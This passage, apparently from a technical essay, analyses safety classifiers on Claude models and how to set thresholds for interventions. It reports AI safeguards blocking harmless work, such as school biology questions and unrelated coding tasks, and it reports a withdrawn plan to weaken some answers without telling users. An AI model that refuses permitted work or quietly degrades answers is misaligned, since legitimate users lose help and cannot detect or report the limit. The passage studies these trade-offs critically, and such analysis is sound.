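Suppose harmless text scores −4 at every token, the threshold is zero, and one unusual word scores +8. Without smoothing, the filter stops the reply at that word. With a 16-token average, the score rises only to (15 × −4 + 8)/16, or −3.25, so the reply continues. If the text turns harmful after that word has left the window, and scores +4 at every token, the average passes zero at the ninth harmful token, so smoothing delays the stop by a few words.

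The training labels could cause wrong blocks too. Each label describes a whole exchange, so a harmless opening that leads to a harmful answer carries the label "harmful". A probe trained in the ordinary way would learn to suspect such openings even when the rest of the exchange is innocent. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at each token by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{s_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{s_{t'}}}$$

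so that the highest-scoring tokens dominate. In a harmful exchange, the probe can give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, a peak is expensive. If ten tokens score +3 and the other 90 score −3, those ten carry 98% of the weight, and training pushes them down. Using smoothing and weighting together worked better than using either one.

### What the published refusal rates measure

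Sharma and colleagues tested a filter for chemical-weapons content on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. Assuming the filter only added refusals, the 95% interval for the increase is about 0.2 to 0.55 points. The filter also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Cunningham and colleagues used a shadow deployment, in which a filter records what it would have blocked in live traffic but blocks nothing. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, their final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A shadow deployment measures the action rate on real traffic and preserves the answers that the filter would have withheld, so reviewers can check whether each block would have been right. To estimate misses, they would also need a random sample of the exchanges that the filter didn't flag. A shadow deployment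 can't show how users would respond to a block, for instance by rewording the question or giving up.

Much of the difference between the earlier 0.38% and the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues compare it with may not come from the better filter. The 0.38% is a rise in refusals per conversation, while the 0.05% is a share of queries. The two filters also covered different subjects and ran on different traffic. A fairer comparison is with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of production queries.

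| Filter | Relative cost | Production queries refused | Serious failures in adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, small language model first | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Two stages, probe first | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

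In this comparison, the final system refused about a third fewer queries than the older design, but more than either of the two systems developed in between. Its clearest advantage is its lower cost. It also had the lowest rate of serious failures, but one failure is too few to rank it reliably above the other two newer systems.

The first two filters in the table had thresholds that gave the same 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, yet one refused almost twice as many production queries as the other. To know how often a filter will act, a designer has to test it on the traffic it will serve.

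### Why most blocks can be wrong

If harmful requests are rare enough, most of a filter's blocks will be mistakes, even if it blocks only 0.05% of harmless requests. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful. A filter that catches 90 of them and blocks 0.05% of the other 999,900 makes about 500 wrong blocks, so only about 15% of its blocks are right.

The share of the same filter's blocks that are right depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If 1,000 of the million exchanges are harmful, the filter makes 900 right blocks and about 500 wrong ones, so 64% are right. If only 10 are harmful, fewer than 2% of its blocks are right. With 100 harmful exchanges, the filter would have to block no more than about 0.009% of harmless exchanges, or one in 11,000, for at least half of its blocks to be right.

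The example treats 0.05% as the rate of wrong blocks, but the shadow deployment measured all flags, including correct ones. If the system flagged 500 exchanges in a million and 90 of them were harmful, 410 legitimate users would have lost an answer. Calculating the real rate of wrong blocks requires knowing how many of the flagged exchanges were harmful.

A filter can be well made and worth keeping on even if most of its blocks are wrong. The 500 wrong blocks may be acceptable if the 90 right ones prevent severe harm. But a block from such a filter is weak evidence against a user. In this example, treating every blocked user as an attacker would be wrong 85% of the time.

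### Who receives the wrong blocks

Wrong blocks mostly affect people whose work resembles what the filter is meant to block. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter added more wrong refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A low average rate can hide this. If one exchange in 2,000 concerns a particular subject, and the filter blocks every such exchange but no others, its overall refusal rate is only 0.05%.

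In an extreme case, a tester who writes as seconds0 gave 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June 2026. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered all 120.

The overall figure of 36% depends on which subjects the tester chose, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even with no blocks in 45 questions on the other subjects, the true block rate there could be as high as about 6%. But the result for school biology is too lopsided to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which states that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

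Filters can also affect work outside the area they are meant to cover. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos, which only vetted users can access, has more permissive safeguards. Comparing them is therefore close to comparing one model with a filter on and off. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's published results on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos because its cybersecurity safeguards affected tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

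We can't tell from this loss how often the filter acted. Suppose Mythos would have solved 80% of the affected tasks. The filter then acted on about 6% of all tasks if every block made the task fail, but on about 25% if a weaker model took over and solved 60% of the affected tasks.

### Passing or blocking under doubt

Most of the interventions described so far do nothing when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defends the opposite default for cybersecurity. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It calls this extra band of blocked requests a "safety margin" and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

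The case for this policy starts from requests that no classifier could sort correctly, because a researcher and someone planning an attack can use the same words. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could give a malicious user biological capabilities that the user could not find anywhere else. Refusing thousands of requests may be reasonable if missing one dangerous exchange could contribute to a catastrophe.

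The broad filter also allowed an earlier release. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for all users, including the many who never ask about biology. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the model's system card, argues that the realistic alternative to frequent blocks was no public access to a model this strong.

Legitimate users can also lose access when a filter fails to block something it should. In June 2026, the US government learned of a report that Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly enough to comply, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone and restored access 19 days later.

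Filters also wrongly refuse many people who work against the dangers the filters are meant to prevent, such as vaccine researchers and engineers who repair insecure software. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 is still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. If this delays a treatment, the delay is also a harm, though nobody will trace it to a filter.

The appeal to catastrophe also has no natural limit, because a large enough imagined loss would justify blocking any request with the slightest connection to it. To set a limit, a designer has to estimate how much help the model would give beyond what a user could get elsewhere. In the June incident, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and it described the behaviour as routine defensive work. It still trained a stricter classifier, which it reported flagged harmless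 requests more often in routine coding and debugging.

Later evidence from biology suggests that the first margin was much wider than necessary. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for its biology classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, blocks on biology queries fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful requests and on research with both beneficial and harmful uses. If the mix of queries stayed the same, at least that share of the earlier blocks were on requests that Anthropic now considers safe to answer.

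Blocking when a filter is uncertain is therefore easiest to defend as a temporary measure in a narrow domain where the model offers dangerous help that other tools don't. In general traffic, a miss does limited damage, so letting uncertain cases through remains the better default. Between those extremes, the right threshold depends on how much harm a miss does relative to a wrong block.

Comparisons of such policies depend on what each developer counts as a mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Fable 5.1 reports a wider safety margin for cybersecurity and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defines false positives as uses that the classifier is "not intended to block", so a harmless request inside the margin doesn't count. The August announcement on biology counts such requests as false positives. Under the card's definition, a developer could widen the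 margin, refuse more legitimate users and report no additional mistakes. The card also reports that Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, but its summary gives no rate for either.

### Responses between passing and blocking

The harm from a wrong block depends on what the user gets instead. Anthropic now sends most blocked Fable queries to a less capable model, a response it calls a fallback. According to Anthropic's help page, automated checks run on every request, and the switch is meant to be visible to the user. For biology, the fallback is Opus 5, which the company considers generally capable but less useful to someone with harmful aims.

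Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter article, finds the filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepts that Anthropic is being consistent in using them. It quotes the company's view that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal. It also quotes an early figure that more than 95% of Fable sessions had no fallback, so fewer than one in 20 had any. A session can contain many queries, so this rate can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries in the shadow deployment.

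In the example with 500 wrong blocks, suppose the fallback model answers adequately in 80% of those cases. Then 100 users are worse off instead of 500. This improvement can disappear if the designer responds by widening the margin. If wrong blocks rise to 5,000, the same fallback leaves 1,000 users worse off, twice as many as under the narrower filter with outright refusals.

A fallback to a weaker model also answers the harmful requests that the filter caught, so it is suitable only if that model can't give much dangerous help or has adequate safeguards of its own. In a domain where every available model is dangerous, the system still has to refuse.

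Another option is to have the same model give a narrower answer, for example by explaining a general principle and leaving out operational detail. A legitimate user can still get much of the value, provided they know something is missing. Anthropic initially planned to limit some answers without telling users. According to system-card text quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards would make Fable 5 less effective on requests to help develop frontier language models, through altered prompts, steering vectors or small changes to its weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests could have been affected.

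The company withdrew the plan within 48 hours. The software developer Simon Willison reported that it admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and switched to visible fallbacks, which give a reason to developers who use the model through its API. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred no restriction on such requests.

Hidden limits are also worse than visible blocks in practice. A user who receives a deliberately weakened answer may believe it is the model's best and act on it. They also can't report a mistaken limit they don't know about, so the developer loses one of the main ways to discover wrong blocks.

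A system can also let the exchange pass and review it afterwards. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Claude assesses each conversation after it replies, giving the kind of harm, if any, and a priority score for human review. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with the other classifier, which also makes mistakes.

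A false-positive rate of 1% would be too high for blocking, because the filter would wrongly block about 10,000 of every million harmless conversations. The same rate is more manageable for review, where staff can start with the highest scores and users still get their answers when a flag is wrong. But review happens too late to withhold dangerous information. It suits misuse that builds up over many exchanges, or harm that a developer can still limit by closing an account.

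Developers can also reduce wrong blocks by learning more about their users. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic keeps strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable but lets organisations doing beneficial work in those fields apply for Mythos. Vetting lowers the share of harmful requests that reach the filter. If it leaves one harmful exchange in a million, the filter from the earlier example would make about 500 wrong blocks for every right one, so vetted users need a much less sensitive filter. Vetting helps only users who apply and qualify, so a student with a biology question will probably still be subject to the public filter.

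## Setting the threshold for acting

Every gate produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the intervention starts to act. Tuning the threshold for F1 or setting it at a percentile of past scores doesn't weigh the benefit of a recovery against the harm of a disruption. A rule that does weigh them can build on an older rule for classifiers that may decline to answer.

### From rejecting an answer to acting on one

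In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should reject an input instead of labelling it. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0 and a rejection has a loss of $c$. If the label has a probability $q$ of being wrong, its expected loss is $q$, so the classifier should reject whenever $q > c$. With $c = 0.2$, it labels only the inputs it is at least 80% sure about. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so the classifier should answer whether it is 88% or 96% sure. A gate's score therefore needs to be accurate mainly near the threshold.

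A rejection has a known price, whereas an intervention may repair an answer, break it or make no difference. Let $G$ be the value of a recovery and $L$ the cost of a disruption. If the baseline fails on an input with probability $q$, acting gains $qrG$ on average and loses $(1-q)dL$. Acting is worthwhile when the gain is larger, which gives

$$q > \frac{dL}{rG + dL}$$

If a disruption does as much harm as a recovery does good, this is the whole-task break-even condition with one input's failure probability in place of the task's failure rate. If $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.05$, the threshold is 0.05/0.35, or 14%. If a disruption does three times as much harm as a recovery does good, the threshold rises to 0.15/0.45, or 33%.

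Chow's rule is a special case of the formula. Withholding an answer removes it whether it is right or wrong, so $r$ and $d$ are both 1. Withholding reduces the loss by $1 - c$ when the answer is wrong and increases it by $c$ when the answer is right, so the formula gives a threshold of $c$.

If each action also carries a fixed penalty $k$, such as for computation or delay, the threshold becomes $(dL + k)/(rG + dL)$. In the 14% example, a penalty of 0.02 recoveries per action raises the threshold to 20%. The intervention should never act if $k$ is at least $rG$, because the expected benefit of acting is at most $rG$, even when failure is certain.

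In this rule, $q$ must be the probability of failure on live inputs. As with CAST's tuning set, a probe trained on equal numbers of failures and successes overstates that probability when failures are less common than successes in use. If the model fails on 20% of live inputs, a raw probe score of 14% corresponds to a failure probability of about 4%. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites earlier work by Fumera and colleagues showing that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

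### A worked trade-off

Suppose the baseline fails on 200 of 1,000 inputs, and a gate sorts the inputs into four bands by predicted risk. The intervention has $r = 0.3$ and $d = 0.1$ in every band, and the stakes are equal, so the threshold is 0.1/0.4, or 25%.

| Band | Inputs | Baseline failures | Failure rate | Expected recoveries | Expected disruptions | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 50 | 45 | 90% | 13.5 | 0.5 | +13 |
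| High | 100 | 60 | 60% | 18 | 4 | +14 |
| Medium | 250 | 60 | 24% | 18 | 19 | −1 |
| Low | 600 | 35 | 6% | 10.5 | 56.5 | −46 |

Acting on the two highest-risk bands gains 27 right answers at an action rate of 15% and reaches 105 of the 200 failures (52.5% failure coverage). Acting on every input loses 20 right answers, because the low-risk band contains 565 successes that the intervention could disrupt and only 35 failures it could recover.

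The medium band is just below the threshold, so including it lowers the net total only from 27 to 26. But it also raises failure coverage to 82.5% and expected disruptions from 4.5 to 23.5. Two thresholds with nearly the same net effect can therefore affect users very differently. If a disruption does three times as much harm as a recovery does good, including the medium band causes a net loss equivalent to 39 recoveries.

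A trial of 1,000 inputs would be too small to show whether to include the medium band at equal stakes. About 37 answers in that band would change, so the standard error of the net count would be about 6, compared with an expected loss of about 1.

### The risk-coverage curve

Researchers who study selective classification usually plot such trade-offs as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes how to draw the curve by sorting the inputs from most to least trustworthy, then computing the error rate for the first input, the first two, and so on.

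The equivalent of coverage for an intervention is the share of inputs it leaves alone. The table gives the curve for the worked example, and its last column gives the error rate of the whole system, including on inputs the intervention acts on.

| Share left alone | Error rate among them | Their errors as a share of all inputs | Error rate of the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
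| 95% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 18.7% |
| 85% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 60% | 5.8% | 3.5% | 17.4% |
| 0% | – | 0% | 22.0% |

The error rate among untouched inputs keeps falling as the gate acts more often, and is lowest just before the intervention acts on every input. Measuring error this way is reasonable for a classifier that withholds answers, since each withheld answer carries a fixed penalty that the designer can add separately. But an intervention also makes some correct answers wrong, and the first two error columns leave those out. Only the last column shows that the system performs best when the intervention leaves 85% of inputs alone.

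Papers often reduce the curve to the area under it. That area is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, so it describes a gate whose action rate someone picks at random. It also weights errors on the most trusted inputs heavily: with 1,000 inputs, an error on the most trusted one adds about eleven times as much to the area as an error in the middle of the ranking. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows that the area can improve even when both accuracy and the ranking get worse. It recommends plotting errors as a share of all inputs, as in the table's third column, which reduces that factor from eleven to two. A designer who has already chosen an action rate should compare gates at that rate.

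### Predicting failure is not predicting benefit

The break-even rule treats $r$ and $d$ as constants, but both can vary with the input. A model may fail because it lacks a fact that no steering vector can supply, or because it gave two answers similar probabilities and a small intervention would have helped.

Suppose the intervention recovers none of the failures in the highest-risk band, 30% in the high band, 50% in the medium band and 12 of the 35 in the low band. That is 60 of 200 failures, so the overall recovery rate is still 0.3. If $d$ is also unchanged at 0.1, acting on everything still gives a net loss of 20 right answers. A trial that reported only overall rates would therefore show the same results in this case as in the earlier one. But the best policy now skips the highest-risk band and acts on the middle two, for a net gain of 25. Acting on the top two bands, the policy chosen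 from the average rates, gains only 13.5.

The designer really needs to know how much acting changes the chance of a right answer on input $x$:

$$\tau(x) = P(\text{right with intervention} \mid x) - P(\text{right without it} \mid x)$$

Statisticians call this the conditional average treatment effect, $\tau(x)$. If fixing a failure matters as much as causing one, and acting carries no penalty of its own, the intervention should act wherever $\tau(x)$ is positive, however likely the baseline is to fail.

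An intervention may do little for the people who need it most. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) report a large field experiment on reminders to renew financial aid, involving more than 53,000 college students in New York. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43%. Giving priority to the students least likely to file worked very poorly. Giving priority to students with an intermediate chance of filing worked best, and reminding half of the students this way achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone.

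One of their simplest models explains why by assuming that a reminder adds the same amount to every student's log-odds of filing. An increase of 0.5 raises a student's probability of filing from 5% to 8%, from 50% to 62%, or from 95% to 97%. A steering vector that slightly favours the right answer could behave the same way, helping most where the language model's probability of answering correctly is near 50%.

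Benefit is much harder to estimate than need. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five randomised trials, including job training, small school classes and acupuncture for headaches. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited somewhat more on average, but benefit varied widely in ways that risk didn't explain. Targeting by treatment effect was substantially better than targeting by risk when the researchers gave their model part of the outcomes in advance. Without those outcomes, most of the trials didn't have enough data to estimate treatment effects accurately.

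Designers of model interventions have an easier task because they can run each calibration example with and without the intervention and see whether it causes a recovery, a disruption or no change. They can train a model to predict these outcomes directly, much as Xiao and colleagues' gate predicted an agent's success with and without another look. Data can still be scarce. In the worked example, running the intervention on all 1,000 inputs would change about 140 answers, which is few for training a probe on thousands of activations.

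A compromise is to keep the failure score but measure the net effect separately in each score band. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reproduces a similar plot of estimated benefit against baseline risk, and treats a nonlinear relationship as a sign that ranking by risk alone is suboptimal. However, ranking by risk puts cases in the wrong order only where benefit falls as risk rises, so a curve that bends but keeps rising doesn't affect the ranking.

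The same work notes that there can be moral reasons to help those at highest risk first, even if others would benefit more. A designer can include such reasons by giving recoveries on some inputs a larger $G$. But when Sharma and Wilder could estimate effects reliably, targeting by effect typically remained better than targeting by risk, even under preferences that favoured the worse-off.

### Whether internal signals predict steering success

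*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found that steering vectors moved the model towards the intended behaviour on average, but moved 29% to 43% of individual samples the opposite way. An ideal gate would identify those samples beforehand and leave them unsteered.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) looked for such signals in two Gemma 2 models. It measured how many next tokens were plausible and how far steering moved the model's predictions towards the target concept's vocabulary. Two judge models scored the text on a combination of how strongly it expressed the concept and how coherent it was. A regression on the two signals and the steering strength explained 47% of the variation in one judge's scores and 54% in the other's.

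That is real predictive power, but a gate can't use it to determine when to act. Every text began with the same neutral prompt, "I think", so the differences came from nine concepts, two ways of finding the vector, two ways of applying it and 16 strengths. The study therefore predicts which configuration works, not which input benefits. The signals also covered all 30 tokens of each text, so the prediction came after the text was complete.

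Other predictors mostly help with the earlier decision about whether to deploy a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that vectors work more reliably when the contrasting training examples differ in a consistent direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) finds that steering is stronger at layers that represent the concept in a form that feeds directly into the model's output. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) studies features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into more interpretable parts. Crowding by features with similar directions predicted how easily a feature could steer the model. How often features were active together did not predict this, although most of the tested features never fired on the small set of reference prompts.

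In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came closer to a per-input signal. They generated 1.4 million steered replies with three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. A judge model labelled each reply as understeered (the concept is missing), successful or oversteered (the reply no longer answers the prompt coherently). The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the label by comparing activations with and without steering over the first six tokens. For steering vectors made from average differences, the classifier's F1 score, averaged over the three labels, was about 0.8 on familiar concepts and 0.72 on new ones.

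The classifier caught 87% to 93% of oversteered replies, but mistook 20% to 37% of successful ones for understeered. These errors suit a gate that does nothing by default. The gate could steer the first six tokens, run the classifier, and restart the reply without steering unless the prediction was success. Most incoherent replies would then never reach the user, and when the classifier mistook a success for understeering, the only harm would be a missed recovery.

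Fan and colleagues excluded every case in which the unsteered reply already showed the concept. Their classifier therefore provides some information about $r$ but none about $d$, and a gate needs both. They instead used it to choose a steering strength. Trying up to 20 strengths in the classifier's order achieved about 98% of the success of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as many tokens.

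### Abstaining where good policies disagree

A designer can compare whole policies and abstain where the data don't favour one over another, rather than estimate the benefit on every input. Sawarni and colleagues do this for choices between two actions, such as treating a patient or not. Their algorithm splits the data in half and finds the policy that performs best on the first half. It then takes every other policy that performs almost as well and changes each one to abstain wherever it disagrees with the best policy. Finally, it tests these abstaining policies on the second half and picks the one that does best.

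In the worked example, acting on the top two bands gains 27 answers and acting on the top three gains 26. That difference is too small for the data to show which policy is better, and the two policies differ only in whether they act on the medium band. If they were the only near-optimal policies, the algorithm could abstain in that band but in no other.

With a bonus for abstaining, the limit on the shortfall relative to the best policy that never abstains shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 100 times as much data, the limit falls about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. Learning is faster because the learner can abstain on close cases, where it would need the most data to find the better action. But halving the bonus doubles the limit, and leaving a model unchanged earns no bonus.

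The safe-improvement version of the algorithm removes this problem. It learns one abstaining policy for each of several bonuses, then replaces every abstention with the action an existing baseline policy would take. For a model intervention, the baseline is to leave the input alone. The algorithm tests the policies on held-out data, starting with the smallest bonus, and accepts the first one whose improvement over the baseline has a lower confidence limit above zero. The bonus only controls how readily the learner abstains and plays no part in the final test. If no policy passes, the baseline stays in place.

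Sawarni and colleagues tested this version on synthetic data at a 5% error level. Across more than 2,000 repetitions, its rate of false improvements stayed at or below 5%. Testing only the best-looking policy worked better with 500 examples or fewer, but with 1,000 or more, the abstaining version found improvements more often, and they were larger. These experiments recorded only one action's outcome per example, so a designer with paired runs of a model might need less data.

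### Thresholds with a guarantee

The methods so far aim for the best average result. A designer may instead want a firm limit on disruptions, however good or bad the gate's score is. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to set a threshold that keeps an expected loss below a chosen limit without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed.

To apply their method, give an input a loss of 1 if the intervention acts on it and breaks a right answer, and 0 otherwise. The designer runs the intervention on all $n$ calibration inputs and counts $B(\lambda)$, the number of disruptions that a gate with threshold $\lambda$ would have caused. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

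$$\frac{B(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is now the tolerated share of inputs that the intervention breaks. The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the possibility that the next input is a disruption. With 1,000 examples and a limit of 1%, the threshold may cause at most nine disruptions in calibration. In the worked example, acting on the top two bands would usually qualify, with 4.5 expected disruptions, but adding the whole medium band would not. If no threshold qualifies, the method falls back on the most conservative setting, which here means never acting. With a 1% limit, that always happens when there are fewer than 99 examples.

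The guarantee requires that raising the threshold never increases the loss on any input. A gate that applies a fixed intervention to the whole input meets this condition, because a higher threshold can only cancel the intervention. A token-level gate may not, since steering fewer tokens can occasionally break an answer that steering more would have left correct. MERA may not either, because its threshold also sets the size of the shift. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition doesn't hold, the method can fail by an arbitrarily large amount. Their remedy is to count an input as broken at one threshold if the intervention breaks it at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee, but the result may be too cautious to be useful unless the loss was already nearly monotone. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this remedy with applying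 the same correction to the average loss, which is less cautious, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a guarantee for that version only as the calibration set grows without limit.

A limit on the share of actions that do damage also breaks the condition, because cancelling a harmless action raises that share. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, gives a guarantee for losses of this kind that depends on how stable the threshold is. If removing one calibration example moves the threshold past at most $K$ other examples, the limit $\alpha$ loosens by up to

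$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\, 1-\alpha)\,E[K]}{n+1}$$

If the limit is 10%, there are 1,000 examples and $K$ averages 5, the guaranteed limit becomes 10.9%. $K$ should be small if the score ranks inputs well, and the designer can estimate $K$ by resampling the calibration set.

These guarantees all hold on average over both the next input and the draw of calibration data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) makes explicit. An unlucky calibration set can produce a threshold whose risk exceeds the limit for as long as it stays in use. *Learn then Test*, an earlier method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), addresses this by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its risk is too high. The designer keeps only the thresholds for which the test rejects that hypothesis. With a chosen probability, such as 90%, every remaining threshold then has a risk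 within the limit. The risk doesn't have to be monotone, so the method can also test whether the net effect is positive.

This stronger guarantee permits fewer disruptions than conformal risk control, which allowed nine in 1,000 examples with a 1% limit. At 90% confidence, a single threshold passes with at most five. If the designer tests 20 thresholds and divides the 10% chance of error among them (a Bonferroni correction), each passes with at most two.

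Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids the correction for multiple tests. The designer starts with the threshold most likely to pass, tests each one at the full error level and stops at the first failure. For a limit on disruptions, the natural order is from strictest to loosest. That order works badly for the net effect, because a very strict gate acts too rarely to show a net benefit. For example, three recoveries and no disruptions give a one-sided sign-test probability of 1/8, which fails at the 10% level and ends the search. The designer should instead start in the middle of the range, or start from several points and divide the error level among them.

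### What breaks the guarantee

These methods assume that live inputs come from the same source as the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the effect of a shift using total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two sources give to any event. Their general bound sums this distance over all the calibration examples, so with 1,000 examples even a distance of 0.001 makes the bound useless. A much tighter bound holds if the examples are independent draws from one source. The threshold is then fixed before the live input arrives, and the expected loss can rise by no more than the distance. With a 1% limit and a distance of 0.05, the intervention might break up to 6% of inputs.

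If the mix of inputs is the only thing that has changed, the designer can reweight the calibration examples. Suppose coding questions make up a tenth of the calibration set but half of live traffic. Each coding example should then get a weight of 5, and every other example a weight of about 0.56. Reweighting doesn't help if the intervention has started to affect the same kind of question differently, for instance after a model update.

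Reusing data also invalidates the guarantee. A probe usually separates its own training examples better than new ones, so a threshold set on those examples will look safer than it is. The same bias builds up gradually when a team adjusts its gate after each disappointing result and rechecks it on the same calibration set. In fixed-order testing, even choosing the order after looking at the calibration results counts as reuse.

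Trying many candidates has a similar effect. If 20 thresholds all exceed the limit and each has a 10% chance of passing by luck, independent tests would pass at least one of them 88% of the time. Neighbouring thresholds give similar results, so the real figure is lower. MERA's margin includes a correction for testing ten candidates. Conformal risk control needs no such correction along a single monotone scale, but its guarantee doesn't cover an additional search over layers, vectors and strengths. A designer can run that wider search on one part of the data, then set or test the threshold for the chosen combination on another.

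## Whether selective intervention hides failures on hard cases

A threshold can pass a test for average gain and keep disruptions within a limit while leaving the model's worst failures in place. The objection to selective intervention is that this happens because the gate acts where problems are easy to detect and fix, and does nothing where the model performs worst.

Suppose a model answers 800 easy inputs and 200 hard ones, with these results:

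| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| **Wrong without the intervention** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Recoveries** | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| **Disruptions** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **Wrong with the intervention** | 43 | 119 | 162 |
| **Accuracy without the intervention** | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| **Accuracy with the intervention** | 94.6% | 40.5% | 83.8% |

Overall accuracy rises by 3.8 points, and the intervention makes only 4 of 800 correct answers wrong. But accuracy on hard inputs rises by only half a point, and their share of errors grows from 60% to 73%. The intervention corrects 21% of failures overall, including 50% of the easy ones but less than 2% of the hard ones.

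There is one fewer hard failure than before, so hard cases' larger share of the remaining errors isn't a harm in itself. The share matters if hard failures do more damage than easy ones. If each does five times as much, the intervention reduces the number of errors by 19% but total damage by only 6%.

It also matters if people check the model less because its average has improved. Suppose users previously caught half of the 200 errors and missed 100. If they now catch fewer than 38% of the remaining 162, they miss more errors than before.

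Only a run with the intervention always on can show whether the gate caused the failures on hard cases. If that run fixed 30 hard failures and broke 10 hard successes, abstaining lost 19 correct answers. If it fixed 10 and broke 30, abstaining was the right choice.

### When classifiers abstain

The best-known evidence that selective intervention hides failures on hard cases comes from classifiers that withhold an answer when their confidence is low. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested such classifiers on five datasets in which a feature that often accompanies the right label can mislead the model. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube and miss patients with fluid but no tube, who may still be waiting for treatment. The other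 tasks were identifying hair colour, telling waterbirds from landbirds, detecting toxic comments, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained on more inputs, but the group with the lowest accuracy before any abstention did not always benefit. On the hair-colour dataset, that group's accuracy fell as abstention increased. On the bird, X-ray and comment datasets, it sometimes rose a little and sometimes fell. On the sentence-pair dataset, it rose from 65% to 75% when the classifier answered half of the inputs, but the next-worst group improved more, from 77% to 95%.

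Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin $m$, which equals the classifier's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. A classifier with threshold $\tau$ withholds every answer whose margin lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so its accuracy on the rest is

$$A(\tau) = \frac{P(m \ge \tau)}{P(m \ge \tau) + P(m \le -\tau)}$$

For a broad class of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising the confidence threshold provably increases accuracy if accuracy starts at 50% or more and decreases it otherwise. So if a model is wrong on most of a group, its confident answers on that group are even more likely to be wrong.

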